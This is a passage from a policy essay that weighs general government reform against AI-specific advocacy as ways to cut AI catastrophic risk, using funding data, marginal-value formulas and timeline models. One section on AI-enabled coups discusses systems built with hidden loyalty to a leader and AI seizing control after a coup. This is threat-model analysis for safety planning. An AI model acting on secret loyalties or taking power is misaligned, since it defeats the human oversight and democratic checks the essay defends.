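| COVID-19, 2021 | $65 billion over 7–10 years | No money for the plan as a whole, but a White House office in 2022 | The office has two staff |

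Congress gave presidents most of what they asked for after two diseases that killed almost nobody in the United States, but refused after one that killed more than a million Americans. The size of a disaster is evidently a poor guide to how much prevention will follow. The 2021 request was about nine times larger than the 2005 request, and it came after Congress had spent trillions of dollars on relief, while the two parties were fighting over masks and vaccines.

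International campaigners have a treaty that is not yet in force. Governments began negotiating in 2021, and in May 2025 they adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding text on preventing and responding to pandemics. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, did not vote. The hardest question was what countries should receive for sharing samples of dangerous pathogens. Poorer countries want a guaranteed share of the resulting vaccines, and governments left the details to an annex.

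Buder explains in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that countries cannot start ratifying the treaty until they adopt that annex. They missed their first deadline in May 2026, and Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported in September that one of the treaty's architects feared further delay. Negotiators now aim to finish in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the treaty before it takes effect. An AI treaty that started after a disaster and moved at the same speed would take more than six years, and AI systems would have changed greatly by then.

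### Would a disaster bring good AI policy?

Some people who want AI rules expect little progress until a "warning shot", an AI disaster serious enough to frighten governments but small enough to recover from. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued against the hope that one would bring progress in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022).

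In early 2021, Soares advised people in effective altruism to do all they could to make governments handle biological risks sensibly, as practice for AI. His test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. Restricting it should have been easy, because governments pay for much of it, only a few researchers want it, and a pandemic had just killed millions. Yet by late 2022, he wrote, the campaigners had achieved approximately nothing. AI should be harder to restrict, because it has an enormous industry behind it and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. He argued that anyone who still expects governments to behave well after an AI warning shot must explain why sensible advisers would be so much more influential in 2041 than in 2021.

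The argument is strong against anyone who plans only to wait for a disaster. It is weaker as a judgement on what governments can do, because the vaccine programme succeeded in the same pandemic in which another kind of policy failed. Other participants listed cases in which governments had acted firmly, sometimes before any harm, including the repair of computers before the year 2000, the tracking of asteroids and the American programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons. One of them suggested that a government's response depends on whether the danger threatens decision-makers personally, how suddenly the harm arrives and whether a workable option already exists.

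A defender of Soares replied that controlling advanced AI is harder than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. On that view, people should prefer plans that do not need good government, such as technical research or agreements with companies, to both general reform and AI-specific advocacy. But this assumes that only a near-perfect government response would help. An ordinary response still has value if a testing requirement or a reporting rule can remove part of the risk.

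Others doubted that anyone had made the "valiant effort" Soares described. One asked which campaigns people had run, and recalled that influencing British policy during the pandemic had seemed easy and neglected. Another, with experience of institutional reform, thought the movement had put too little into strategy and had not been patient enough. This critic argued that campaigners outside effective altruism expect a major reform to take six to ten years, and cited an eight-year, $100 million campaign that helped Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, gain the power to negotiate drug prices. Soares was judging the campaigners after less than two years.

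Soares's main example is weaker now, because a government did eventually act on the issue he considered hopeless. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote stricter rules. The order probably owed more to the belief that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory than to the advisers Soares had in mind. It also came five years after the pandemic began, covers only one country, and a later president can cancel it. The record on AI supports him better so far, since Congress had passed no safety law by December in response to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

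The response to an event seems to depend heavily on preparation beforehand. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes how its author, after years of thinking about what a system like ChatGPT would mean, immediately took its release as a warning. Other incidents passed without effect because even experts disagreed about what was happening. Similarly, BARDA could sign contracts within weeks because it already had staff, money and legal powers, while most of the preparedness plans of 2021 had to start with a new vote in Congress.

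Some people share Soares's low opinion of governments and conclude that institutional reform must come first. They argue that if governments could not manage COVID-19, campaigners should be trying to replace the institutions that failed, and that effective altruists have settled for small changes to existing ones. They want experiments with new cities that write their own laws, and with prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Successful designs could then spread to national governments.

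Supporters of this view accept that reform is a long-term project and that AI may not leave enough time for it. They argue that it would still help if AI develops more slowly than expected or reform happens faster. That is possible, but the experiments would have to succeed and a large government would then have to be persuaded to adopt the reforms, and each step could take a decade. The experiments would also have done nothing about the rule that held up testing in February 2020. In reply to Soares, a researcher who works on AI policy inside government made a more practical version of the argument, writing that good proposals often fail because the people behind them never asked anyone who understands how large organisations work. A campaign can fix that by hiring a former official before it drafts the bill.

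## Estimating what more money or effort would add

BARDA's part in the COVID-19 vaccines was worth many times the agency's modest budget, but that is an average over everything BARDA had spent, and the next dollar might not do as well. Someone choosing between general reform and AI-specific advocacy needs to know the marginal value of each, which is what one more dollar or year of work would add given the money and people already there.

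### The formula

Effective altruists usually estimate marginal value by multiplying three quantities, a method that 80,000 Hours helped to popularise:

Marginal value = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Importance is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources, such as 10%, would solve. Neglectedness is one divided by the resources the problem already receives, because a dollar increases a small field's resources by a larger percentage than a big field's.

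To derive the formula, let V be the value of solving the whole problem, R the yearly resources, and p(R) the share of the problem those resources solve. An extra dollar solves a further p′(R), the slope of p(R), so it is worth V × p′(R). Multiplying and dividing by R gives V × [R × p′(R)] × [1/R]. The middle term is progress per proportional rise in resources, and 1/R is neglectedness.

Suppose a field spends $100 million a year, and spending 10% more would solve a further 0.2% of its problem. Each $1 million of the extra $10 million would then solve 0.02%. In an equally tractable field that spends $1 billion, a 10% increase would cost $100 million and solve the same 0.2%, so each extra dollar would solve a tenth as much.

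R cancels out when you multiply the three terms, so anyone who can directly estimate what a dollar would achieve doesn't need them. They help only because people find it easier to guess what 10% more staff would do for a field than what $1,000 would do.

The size of a field also depends on how it is defined. If a donor defines the problem as "AI training for one state senate committee", nobody else pays for it, so its neglectedness is infinite and the project looks superb. And a field may have little funding for a good reason. Few donors fund campaigns to cap donations to super PACs, probably because courts strike down such caps.

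The formula also assumes a smooth curve, which lawmaking rarely follows. The 1998 tobacco bill won 57 of the 60 votes it needed, so the money spent winning them produced no law, though enough additional money to win three more votes would have produced a very large one. R also leaves out opponents' money, even though a safety campaign facing a rich industry needs more money to achieve the same result. For someone choosing a career, gaps in the field matter more than the total, because a field with plenty of researchers may have nobody who has drafted a bill.

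### What each field already receives

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders of AI safety. Their figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Both totals count some money twice, because some funders give through others. The 2026 figure also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of its grants in this area.

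Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and recruitment in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

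Little of this pays for AI-specific advocacy. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new organisation for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. US charitable foundations may not directly support candidates or parties, and tax law restricts their support for lobbying. Some donors favour binding rules. Jaan Tallinn, who finances much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants liability laws, certification of data centres and off-switches. The fund expected to give $64 million in 2026, more than safety groups and critics of the industry spent on the midterms. Nobody publishes a total for AI policy work.

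The largest potential source of new money is the wealth of Anthropic's staff. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March 2026 that the company's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the company's valuation of $380 billion, the pledges were worth about $37.8 billion, more than five times what Coefficient has given away since 2011. Fortune (2026) linked the pledges to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's worry that the gains from AI will end up with a small group of people.

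Not all of that money will arrive, and much of it will go elsewhere. The pledges are not legally binding, rich donors often take years to start giving on a large scale, and the share price could fall. Donors with effective altruist advisers may choose malaria nets instead. If the founders spent a tenth of the $37.8 billion each year, and a quarter of that went to AI safety (both fractions are illustrative), the field would gain about $950 million a year, roughly one and a half times its expected total for 2026.

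*Field in Focus* (Griffin, Lobeck and colleagues, 2024) estimated that foundations gave between $2.7 billion and $3.4 billion a year to support American democracy in 2021 and 2022, up from about $2 billion a year four years earlier. It combined a public database of grants with a survey of 37 foundations, because the database missed more than half of what some of them had given. Even the high estimate is only 0.7% of American philanthropy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports a broader count of $9.7 billion in 2022, nearly twice the 2018 figure.

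According to Beaty (2026), in *We will not be intimidated into silence*, George Soros's Open Society Foundations have since pledged $300 million over five years, some of it for economic security, and the MacArthur Foundation has pledged $100 million. Complete figures won't be available for years. Most of this money would do little to help a legislature understand AI. Of the funders that Griffin and colleagues surveyed, 86% had paid for voter engagement and 76% for the protection of voting rights.

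Work on state capacity gets much less money. The Recoding America Fund, which Jennifer Pahlka helped set up in autumn 2025, aims to raise $120 million and spend it over six years on better hiring, simpler procedures and better technology in federal and state government (FedScoop, *In the age of DOGE, new venture aims war chest at government*). It was still raising the money at its launch. StateScoop reports a $10 million round of grants involving the fund, with awards of up to $2 million. Three of the grants that the think tank Niskanen Center received for state capacity work total about $477,000, according to its *Niskanen Funders July 2026 Update*.

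| Field | Yearly amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $570 million (2025), $1.85 billion expected (2026) | Thirteen funders on Manifund's list, mostly research and recruitment |
| US democracy | $2.7–3.4 billion (2021–22) | Foundations only, as Griffin and colleagues estimate |
| US democracy, broader count | $9.7 billion (2022) | Foundations, donor-advised funds and other grant makers, from The Chronicle of Philanthropy |
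| State capacity | $20 million | The Recoding America Fund alone, if it reaches its target |

### Whether AI work is still neglected

For most of its history, the field of AI risk was tiny. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace it to a few private donors and two small organisations. One of those organisations, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI and turned to the dangers only in 2005. When a field's total funding is a few million dollars a year, one more salary increases it by a large proportion. Toby Ord's comparison, in which broad work received tens of thousands of times more than narrow work, dates from when the field was still nearly that small.

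Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, gave the same reason for not spending more on American democracy. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the United States matters a great deal but its democracy is "not as neglected" as other problems.

Total AI safety funding more than tripled between 2025 and 2026. If tractability and importance had stayed the same, each new dollar would now do less than a third of what it did a year earlier. Coefficient argues that they have changed, because dangerous systems may arrive sooner than experts expected and the field has more good projects than people to run them. It also says it will keep rejecting good proposals, so there is evidently a limit to what it will fund.

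According to Coefficient Giving, that limit is staff time rather than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written from inside Coefficient, explains that when the organisation hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have directed usually sit in an account for another year. Someone who can judge proposals well may therefore add more than a donor. The training organisation BlueDot Impact offers up to $200,000 to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full time, and someone entering state government reform would struggle to find an equivalent.

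The new money will not reach every kind of AI work equally. Transformer reports a prediction that donors from the AI industry will avoid "biting the hand" that feeds them and favour groups whose work suits the companies. It considers PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems, unlikely to benefit much. Accepting the money could also damage some groups' credibility, and METR, which evaluates AI models, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Donors with no ties to the industry are therefore most useful to groups lobbying for strict rules, whose funding may hardly grow while research funding rises sharply.

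This sets a high bar for general reform, as an illustrative comparison shows. Suppose donors give $200 million a year to AI policy work, $50 million to state capacity and $3 billion to democracy. State capacity would be the most neglected of the three, the reverse of what effective altruists assumed a decade ago. If all three were equally tractable, a dollar for state capacity would do four times as much as one for AI policy and sixty times as much as one for democracy.

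But for someone whose goal is AI safety, tractability has to be measured by progress in reducing catastrophic risk from AI. On these figures, a 10% rise in state capacity funding costs $5 million, and the same rise for AI policy costs $20 million. Reform is the better buy only if its $5 million reduces AI risk by more than a quarter as much as the $20 million does. That would be hard to achieve, because most of the reform money goes to benefits systems and permit offices. Neglectedness also depends on which spending counts as reform. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology alone, and if that counts, the field is not neglected.

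### Leverage

Reformers reply that donations to reform can influence how the federal government spends about $7 trillion a year. If a $10 million reform made all federal spending 0.001% more productive, it would save $70 million a year, or $7 a year for each dollar donated. Anne Healy, the Recoding America Fund's chief executive, similarly says that small, flexible sums can lead to very large changes in government.

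This figure is smaller for AI, for two reasons. First, many others already try to influence government, including public-sector unions, contractors, parties and the agencies themselves, so the reform might have happened without the donor, or these groups might cause it to fail. ChinaTalk's *Jen Pahlka* mentions 7,119 pages of rules for unemployment insurance in New Jersey and gives her view that even obvious repairs are hard because nearly every dysfunctional policy benefits somebody. Second, most federal spending goes to pensions, health care, defence and interest. If the donor's money made the difference half the time, and one federal dollar in 10,000 bore on AI catastrophic risk, the $70 million would shrink to $3,500 a year.

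Suppose that a $1 million campaign raised the chance that Congress would increase the annual budget of the American testing centre, CAISSI, from $10 million to $100 million, the sum Obernolte proposed and withdrew, by ten percentage points. The expected gain is $9 million a year, all of it spent on AI. These inputs are made up, but they could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without changing the ranking. Counting dollars undervalues reform in one respect, because CAISSI could not use $100 million if federal rules kept it from hiring anyone. That is a reason to change the hiring rules for CAISSI, which costs much less than changing them for two million people.

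General reform might still reach AI through efforts such as the Recoding America Fund. Its advisory council includes Dean Ball, who advised President Trump on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on it. But the fund began with state governments, and Robert Gordon, who leads its work with states, said its projects would depend on each governor's priorities. He expected broad agreement on goals such as quick service at the motor vehicle office. Michael Leahy, Maryland's former chief information officer, welcomed the fund but wanted to hear more about which problems it meant to solve.

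Philanthropy can also increase its impact by training people before governments are ready to hire them. Berger said official AI safety institutes had struggled to keep staff, and that people trained in nonprofits could later work for regulators. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory that Coefficient helped start, was one of the two main groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the break-in at Hugging Face.

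### The model of 41 institutions

In its 2021 framework, the Effective Institutions Project tried to estimate marginal value for institutions directly. The framework estimates how much good a particular change would do if an institution adopted it, how long the change would last, and how much outside support would improve its chances. It then subtracts the harm a clumsy attempt might do, for instance by crowding out a better one in the next five years.

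That method needs a definite plan, and the project had none for most institutions. So it compared 41 institutions using a looser version, in which it assumed $100 million would go into a well-researched strategy for each one and estimated what that might achieve. The model has more than 1,700 variables and accounts for how hard each institution is to influence and for improvements that would happen anyway.

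The researchers started from a chance of about 8% that, within a century, humanity would suffer a disaster it could never recover from. They estimated that work on all 41 institutions could reduce that chance by up to 1.2 percentage points, with more than 70% of the reduction coming from the top ten. On those figures, spending $1 billion on the top ten removes about 0.84 points and spending $3.1 billion on the other 31 removes about 0.36, so a dollar reduces the risk roughly seven times as much in the top ten. If the ratio is even half that, a funder should focus on a few powerful bodies rather than on government as a whole.

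The researchers acknowledged that their numbers are weak. For 24 of the 41 institutions, the profile came from desk research by someone with no special knowledge of the subject. The estimates are close to upper limits and leave out the harm that a particular campaign might do. The researchers took their risk estimates from a database that gives AI much higher figures than other dangers, which helped AI companies dominate the long-term ranking.

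One reader objected that the ranking seemed to reflect an institution's power more than its openness to change. Ian David Moss, the lead author, replied that the model already assumed that large, bureaucratic organisations are harder to influence. He also wrote that he had once considered dropping the model and publishing only a survey that asked 30 experts to name the world's most powerful institutions. Effective Institutions Project advised readers to learn more about the institutions before trying to change them. The need for this research is the main limitation for a donor, because the model estimates the value of a good $100 million plan for the National Security Council, and nobody has written that plan.

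### How long reforms take

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks improving institutions is a good goal but has given two reasons for not focusing on it himself. He considers timing a big problem, since reforms may mature after the AI decisions they are meant to improve. He also finds it very hard to name a reform that would improve decisions in general, because nobody can predict the long-run effects of something like a new voting system as circumstances change. He prefers to work out which measures would reduce the largest risks, then look for institutional changes that would help governments judge and adopt those measures.

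The history of reform supports him on prediction. When California adopted the ballot initiative in 1911, nobody could have foreseen that voters would use it to raise the cigarette tax. The tobacco industry could use initiatives just as effectively.

His worry about timing depends on the reform, as cases from earlier in this history show:

| Change | Type | From start to result |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI taskforce, to its first published tests | Targeted capacity | 13 months |
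| California's frontier AI law, from SB 1047 to SB 53 in force | AI-specific advocacy | About 2 years |
| Britain's Climate Change Act, from campaign to law | Single-issue campaign | 3 years |
| Civil service exams, from the largest US post offices to smaller ones | General reform | 10 years |
| BARDA, from its creation to the COVID-19 vaccines | Targeted capacity | 14 years |
| US tobacco regulation, from the Surgeon General's report to the FDA's powers | Single-issue campaign | 45 years |
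| California's ballot initiative, from its introduction to the tobacco tax | General reform | 77 years |

A campaign can sometimes succeed within two or three years, though the tobacco case shows that campaigns can also be slow. No general reform in the table succeeded that quickly. The Recoding America Fund plans to close after six years, in about 2031, which would be quick for work of this kind.

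Whether six years is soon enough depends on how quickly AI advances, and forecasts vary widely. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked about a broader milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of accurate predictions) in 2047.

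These dates conflict less than they seem to, because a laboratory could automate much of its own research long before AI outdid the best lawyers and managers. OpenAI also has reasons to sound close to its goal, and the forecasters answered in April and May 2026, before the summer's incidents. Neither date marks the start of the danger, since a much less capable system might help a terrorist with a pathogen.

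### The timeline at which the answer changes

The basic model of enactment and execution ignores cost and delay. Both fit in easily:

Risk reduction per dollar = (rise in one factor × the other two factors × chance of arriving in time) ÷ cost

A reform is in time if it takes effect before AI systems can cause a catastrophe. The simplest assumption is that AI systems have the same chance of gaining this ability each year until they do. If there is an even chance that they gain it within M years, a reform that takes L years has a 0.5^(L/M) chance of being in time. If M is ten, a reform that takes ten years has a 50% chance, and one that takes 20 years has a 25% chance.

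Every figure in the following example is illustrative. As before, a rule has a 0.3 chance of enactment and a 0.4 chance of good execution, and would remove 20% of the risk. A donor has $10 million and three choices:

- AI-specific advocacy raises the chance of enactment by 0.05 after two years, which removes 0.4% of the risk.
- Targeted capacity raises the chance of good execution by 0.08 after three years, which removes 0.48%.
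- General reform raises the chance of good execution by 0.10 after eight years, which removes 0.6%. The rise of 0.10 is about what the postal reforms would imply.

Multiplying each gain by the chance of arriving in time gives the percentage of AI catastrophic risk that the $10 million removes:

| Even chance that the danger arrives by | Advocacy | Targeted capacity | General reform |
|---|---|---|---|
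| March 2028 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| End of 2031 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| End of 2036 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| End of 2047 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| End of 2050 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

Advocacy does nearly twenty times as much as general reform if danger is likely to arrive at OpenAI's target date, but general reform is slightly better on the forecasters' dates. General reform overtakes advocacy when M is a little over ten years (early 2037), and overtakes targeted capacity in about 2042. Advocacy is the best of the three only if M is below about four years.

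If general reform would do g times as much good as advocacy with unlimited time, but takes d years longer, it is the better choice when M is greater than d ÷ log₂(g). Here g is 1.5 and d is six. If the reform took 15 years instead of eight, M would have to exceed 22 years, which is longer than the superforecasters' median. If the reform cost $20 million instead of $10 million, g would fall to 0.75, and reform would not be the better choice on any timeline.

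Cost is therefore at least as important as timing, and it is the number reformers can least often supply. The $10 million for reform is probably far too low for anything that changes a whole civil service. The example's figure for advocacy, $2 million per percentage point, is also optimistic. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the 2009 climate bill and moved its chances by 13 points, or about $54 million a point. AI policy has fewer established lobbyists than energy did, which should make influence cheaper, but it is unlikely to be 27 times cheaper. If both costs are wrong by the same factor, the comparison between reform and advocacy still holds.

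Raising the chance of enactment changes the answer most. If the rule had a 0.7 chance of becoming law, general reform would remove 1.4% of the risk with unlimited time, against 0.4% for advocacy, and would overtake advocacy at an M of 3.3 years. Targeted capacity would do better than advocacy even on OpenAI's date. Funding the staff who read the companies' reports is therefore likely to be a better investment in California, where SB 53 is already in force, than in Washington.

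Few people are sure enough of a date to pick one row of the table. A donor who gave equal weight to March 2028 and the end of 2047 would average those two rows and get 0.25 for advocacy, 0.26 for targeted capacity and 0.23 for general reform. Because the numbers are made up, these differences are too small to show which option is best. The numbers do suggest that a person with very uncertain timelines loses little by choosing targeted capacity, whereas general reform removes almost no risk if the danger comes early.

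Delay also affects how much the donor's own money achieves. A field becomes less neglected as it grows, so if Anthropic's founders give billions of dollars to AI safety in 2028, a dollar given to the field in 2026 is worth more than one given afterwards. Coefficient Giving adds that organisations need time to hire and plan, so they can use money better if it comes early. The case for giving early to general reform is less clear, because nobody expects a similar increase in funding there.

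### Distrusting a convenient answer

People usually have a favourite before they make this choice. Gregory Lewis described the resulting error in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016). He imagines someone who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts and then, when asked about human welfare, concludes that giving to the opera is best for that too.

The reform that most improves government in general might also help AI safety, but it is probably not the one that helps AI safety most, since the best option for one purpose is seldom the best for another. Suppose there are 20 possible reforms, and their ranking by benefit to government is unrelated to their ranking by benefit to AI safety. The chance that the same reform tops both lists is one in 20. The two rankings are probably related, which raises the chance, but the top reform on one list is still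 more likely to be near the top of the other than to be first.

If someone who has campaigned for ranked-choice voting since 2010 claims that it is also the most effective protection against AI catastrophe, a funder should ask for evidence that does not depend on the earlier campaign. The same caution applies when an AI company that wants a single national rulebook for commercial reasons says it is also the safest policy, or when a party activist concludes that the best AI strategy is to elect more members of that party.

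The Effective Institutions Project ranked institutions for the next ten years and for the next hundred, and the researchers were surprised that the two rankings were largely the same. They traced some of the agreement to their method. Both rankings gave institutions credit for preparing for extreme events, so a danger that mattered in the long-term ranking also counted in the short-term one. Some of the agreement may be real, because the US presidency is powerful enough to matter for almost any purpose.

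Convergence is more believable when somebody can name a common cause like that one, and when the search started from AI. The project began with institutions in general and ended up working mostly on AI, so its staff had to give up a cause they favoured. A reformer can run a similar test by listing the obstacles to one particular AI rule before looking at any list of reforms. If faster federal hiring is on the list because the agency that would enforce the rule cannot fill its posts, the case for faster hiring rests on the rule. If the reformer has to search for a link to AI afterwards, the money should probably go to something else.

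## Checking whether reform could raise the risk

The estimates so far assume that a reform either lowers AI catastrophic risk or leaves it unchanged, but some reforms might raise it. In the illustrative comparison, $10 million of general reform removed at most 0.6% of the risk, so a side effect that raised the risk by 0.6% would cancel the benefit. Vaintrob's formula, which multiplies an institution's aims by its competence, allows for such harm but doesn't show its source.

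### Faster construction

In the history of climate policy, faster approval of power lines was the best example of a narrow reform that could have rescued a major law. Congress has now passed such a reform, and it also helps companies that build AI.

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on 3 December 2026. According to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), the law tightens deadlines for environmental reviews and generally gives opponents 150 days to challenge an approval in court. Projects with little federal involvement no longer need a review under the National Environmental Policy Act. In *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA*, King, Bower and colleagues (2026) modelled the version that senators introduced in September and estimated that companies would build power lines between regions at nearly three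 times the rate of the past decade.

The administration had already favoured AI construction by executive order in July 2025. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) told agencies to look for exemptions from environmental review for large AI data centres. It also offered the data centres loans, grants, federal land and sites on military bases.

With more data centres, companies can train larger models sooner, which leaves less time for safety work. Suppose faster construction meant that dangerous AI had a 50% chance of arriving within nine years instead of ten. The chance that an eight-year reform would finish before dangerous AI arrives would then fall from 57% to 54%, and the chances for every other slow safety project would fall too.

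Nobody has measured how far permitting reform brings that date forward, but a year is probably too much. Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026) point out in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* that most data centres stand on private land, where state and local officials decide. They cite a monitoring group's count of at least 106 data centres, worth about $198 billion, that stalled amid local opposition in the first half of 2026. Some of the deregulation also came from the Supreme Court, which narrowed the Clean Water Act in 2023. Willson (2026) found in *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping* that developers were building at least 26 data centres in streams and wetlands with streamlined permits, and dozens more with no wetlands permit.

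The new law also imposes costs on data centres. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, estimate that data centres would pay $55 billion towards power lines, $35 billion more than under existing policy. Kircher and Cha (2026), in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability*, reply that the extra charge may push developers to burn gas on site instead, and that the executive branch gains new ways to exempt data centres from environmental rules. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the bill helps data centres but also has drawbacks for them, which seems fair.

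A donor could try to back permitting reform that excludes data centres. Oregon's two senators wanted to ban data centres from public lands, but ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill without any amendments from rank-and-file members. A donor would have had even less say over the details.

Purchasing reform could also raise the risk, because faster purchasing would tend to put AI into military use with less time for testing. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to prefer commercial products and flexible contracts, and by July it had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon could already use flexible contracts, so the order may have made little difference to those deals. Faster purchasing would also help civilian agencies hire outside testers, so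 a reformer worried about AI could seek the faster rules for testing services alone.

### Power in fewer hands

A capable state is more dangerous if a small group can take control of it. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), written for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI companies could use advanced AI to do so. They point out that even dictators now rely on soldiers and civil servants, but AI systems could do that work. Developers might make the systems loyal to one leader, or insert a loyalty nobody else can detect. A few senior people might also keep the strongest abilities in weapons design, strategy and cyberattack for themselves.

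South Korea shows why it matters that people can refuse orders. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent special forces to the National Assembly. Within about three hours, 190 legislators had got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. South Korea has a highly competent state, and an obedient army of machines would have made Yoon's attempt much harder to stop.

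A leader may not need soldiers to seize power. *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) lists an elected leader using AI to dismantle checks and balances as one of the threats. Reforms that help agencies replace staff with AI need particular care because they remove officials who might object to such a move.

A coup of this kind could also end with AI systems in charge. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who seize power with AI have to trust the systems and cannot easily use humans to control them, which would give a system with its own goals a chance to take control. If that is right, a donor who cares only about loss of human control should still worry about coups.

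The remedies, though, require a capable government. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests requiring AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, buying military AI from several suppliers, and having more than one branch of government oversee it. Managing several suppliers takes a competent purchasing office, and legislators cannot oversee systems that nobody on their staff understands. This is a good argument for giving the overseers expertise, but a much weaker one for expertise that answers only to the president. A testing body under White House control, as CAISSI may become, would be badly placed to look for models secretly loyal to a president.

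### Sharper competition between governments

When two rival governments each make better decisions, both can end up worse off. In 1960 many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had helped show that it had at most a few dozen launchers and that the United States was ahead. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. But the satellites later made restraint possible, because the 1972 arms agreement relied on each side being able to watch the other from space.

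A simple game with made-up scores shows why. Each year, two governments choose whether to race on AI or hold back. Each scores 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. In a single year, racing scores higher whatever the other government does, so clearer thinking only makes a government more likely to race.

Now suppose they have agreed to hold back, and each will race permanently once it catches the other cheating. Compared with keeping the agreement, a government that cheats gains 2 points a year until the other side finds out, then loses 2 points a year. If a government values each year at a fraction *w* of the year before, and discovery takes one year, keeping the agreement is worthwhile when *w* is at least 0.5. If discovery takes two years, *w* must be at least 0.71. Better monitoring and more far-sighted politicians both make an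 agreement easier to keep, and reformers can work on either.

The game no longer applies if a short lead would decide the contest permanently. Forethought accepts that very fast progress could tempt a country to cheat and get ahead before its rival noticed. It still thinks an agreement is possible, because spies would probably detect the cheating and few leaders want their economies to change that abruptly. The argument about detection is more convincing for power stations and chip factories, which satellites can see, than for software improvements.

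Politicians already use international rivalry to win support for reforms that add speed. MPR News reports that Speaker Mike Johnson defended the permitting bill partly by arguing that the United States is competing with China.

### Speeding up everything at once

Linch Zhang, who worked with Vaintrob at Rethink Priorities, drew a more general conclusion from her formula. He supposed that a well-run government is at best weakly good for the long-term future and that most other institutions are worse. If so, improving institutions' decisions whatever their aims would have much the same effect as faster technological progress or economic growth. Both bring cures and weapons sooner, so it is unclear whether they make the long-term future safer. Zhang thought much of effective altruism's work on institutions fit this description, including research on forecasting and campaigns for approval voting.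 He was more hopeful about helping institutions with good aims. He also feared that reformers would absorb the values of the institutions they joined, though he reluctantly thought the movement was too small to avoid that risk.

A participant with experience of British policy disagreed about governments, arguing that better diplomacy helps to avoid wars and that bad management can lead to financial crises. Approval voting may also improve politicians' aims by tying them more closely to what voters want. The critic knew of no reformers whose values the government had corrupted, though hundreds of people from the movement worked in British policy. The two agreed on most of the practical advice, which was to choose particular institutions to improve rather than improving institutions indiscriminately.

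The climate evidence partly supports Zhang, since countries that became less corrupt tended to emit more carbon dioxide the following year. His view works best as a starting assumption that a reformer can overturn by showing that a reform would speed up safeguards more than it would speed up AI.

Another participant claimed that strengthening a state without making sure its aims are good is as bad as making AI more capable without aligning it. This is an overstatement where voters can dismiss a government and judges can overrule it, but it would be much closer to the truth in a country where they no longer could.

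### When the rules themselves go wrong

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, argues against AI-specific advocacy from the same distrust of governments. He expects governments to ignore most of the harm from a global catastrophe because it would fall outside their own borders and after the next election. He expects them to protect organised groups, such as copyright holders and drivers' unions, while racing to put AI into weapons. He compares this with nuclear technology, where governments regulated power stations so strictly that the industry stagnated, but built enough weapons to threaten civilisation.

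Tabarrok's other example is NEPA, one of the environmental movement's major victories. He argues that it now obstructs the clean energy that environmentalists want, and that a licensing system for AI could backfire in the same way. Permitting data support his claim about energy. King and colleagues report that the most detailed kind of NEPA review takes a median of 34 months for a power line and 15 months for a pipeline.

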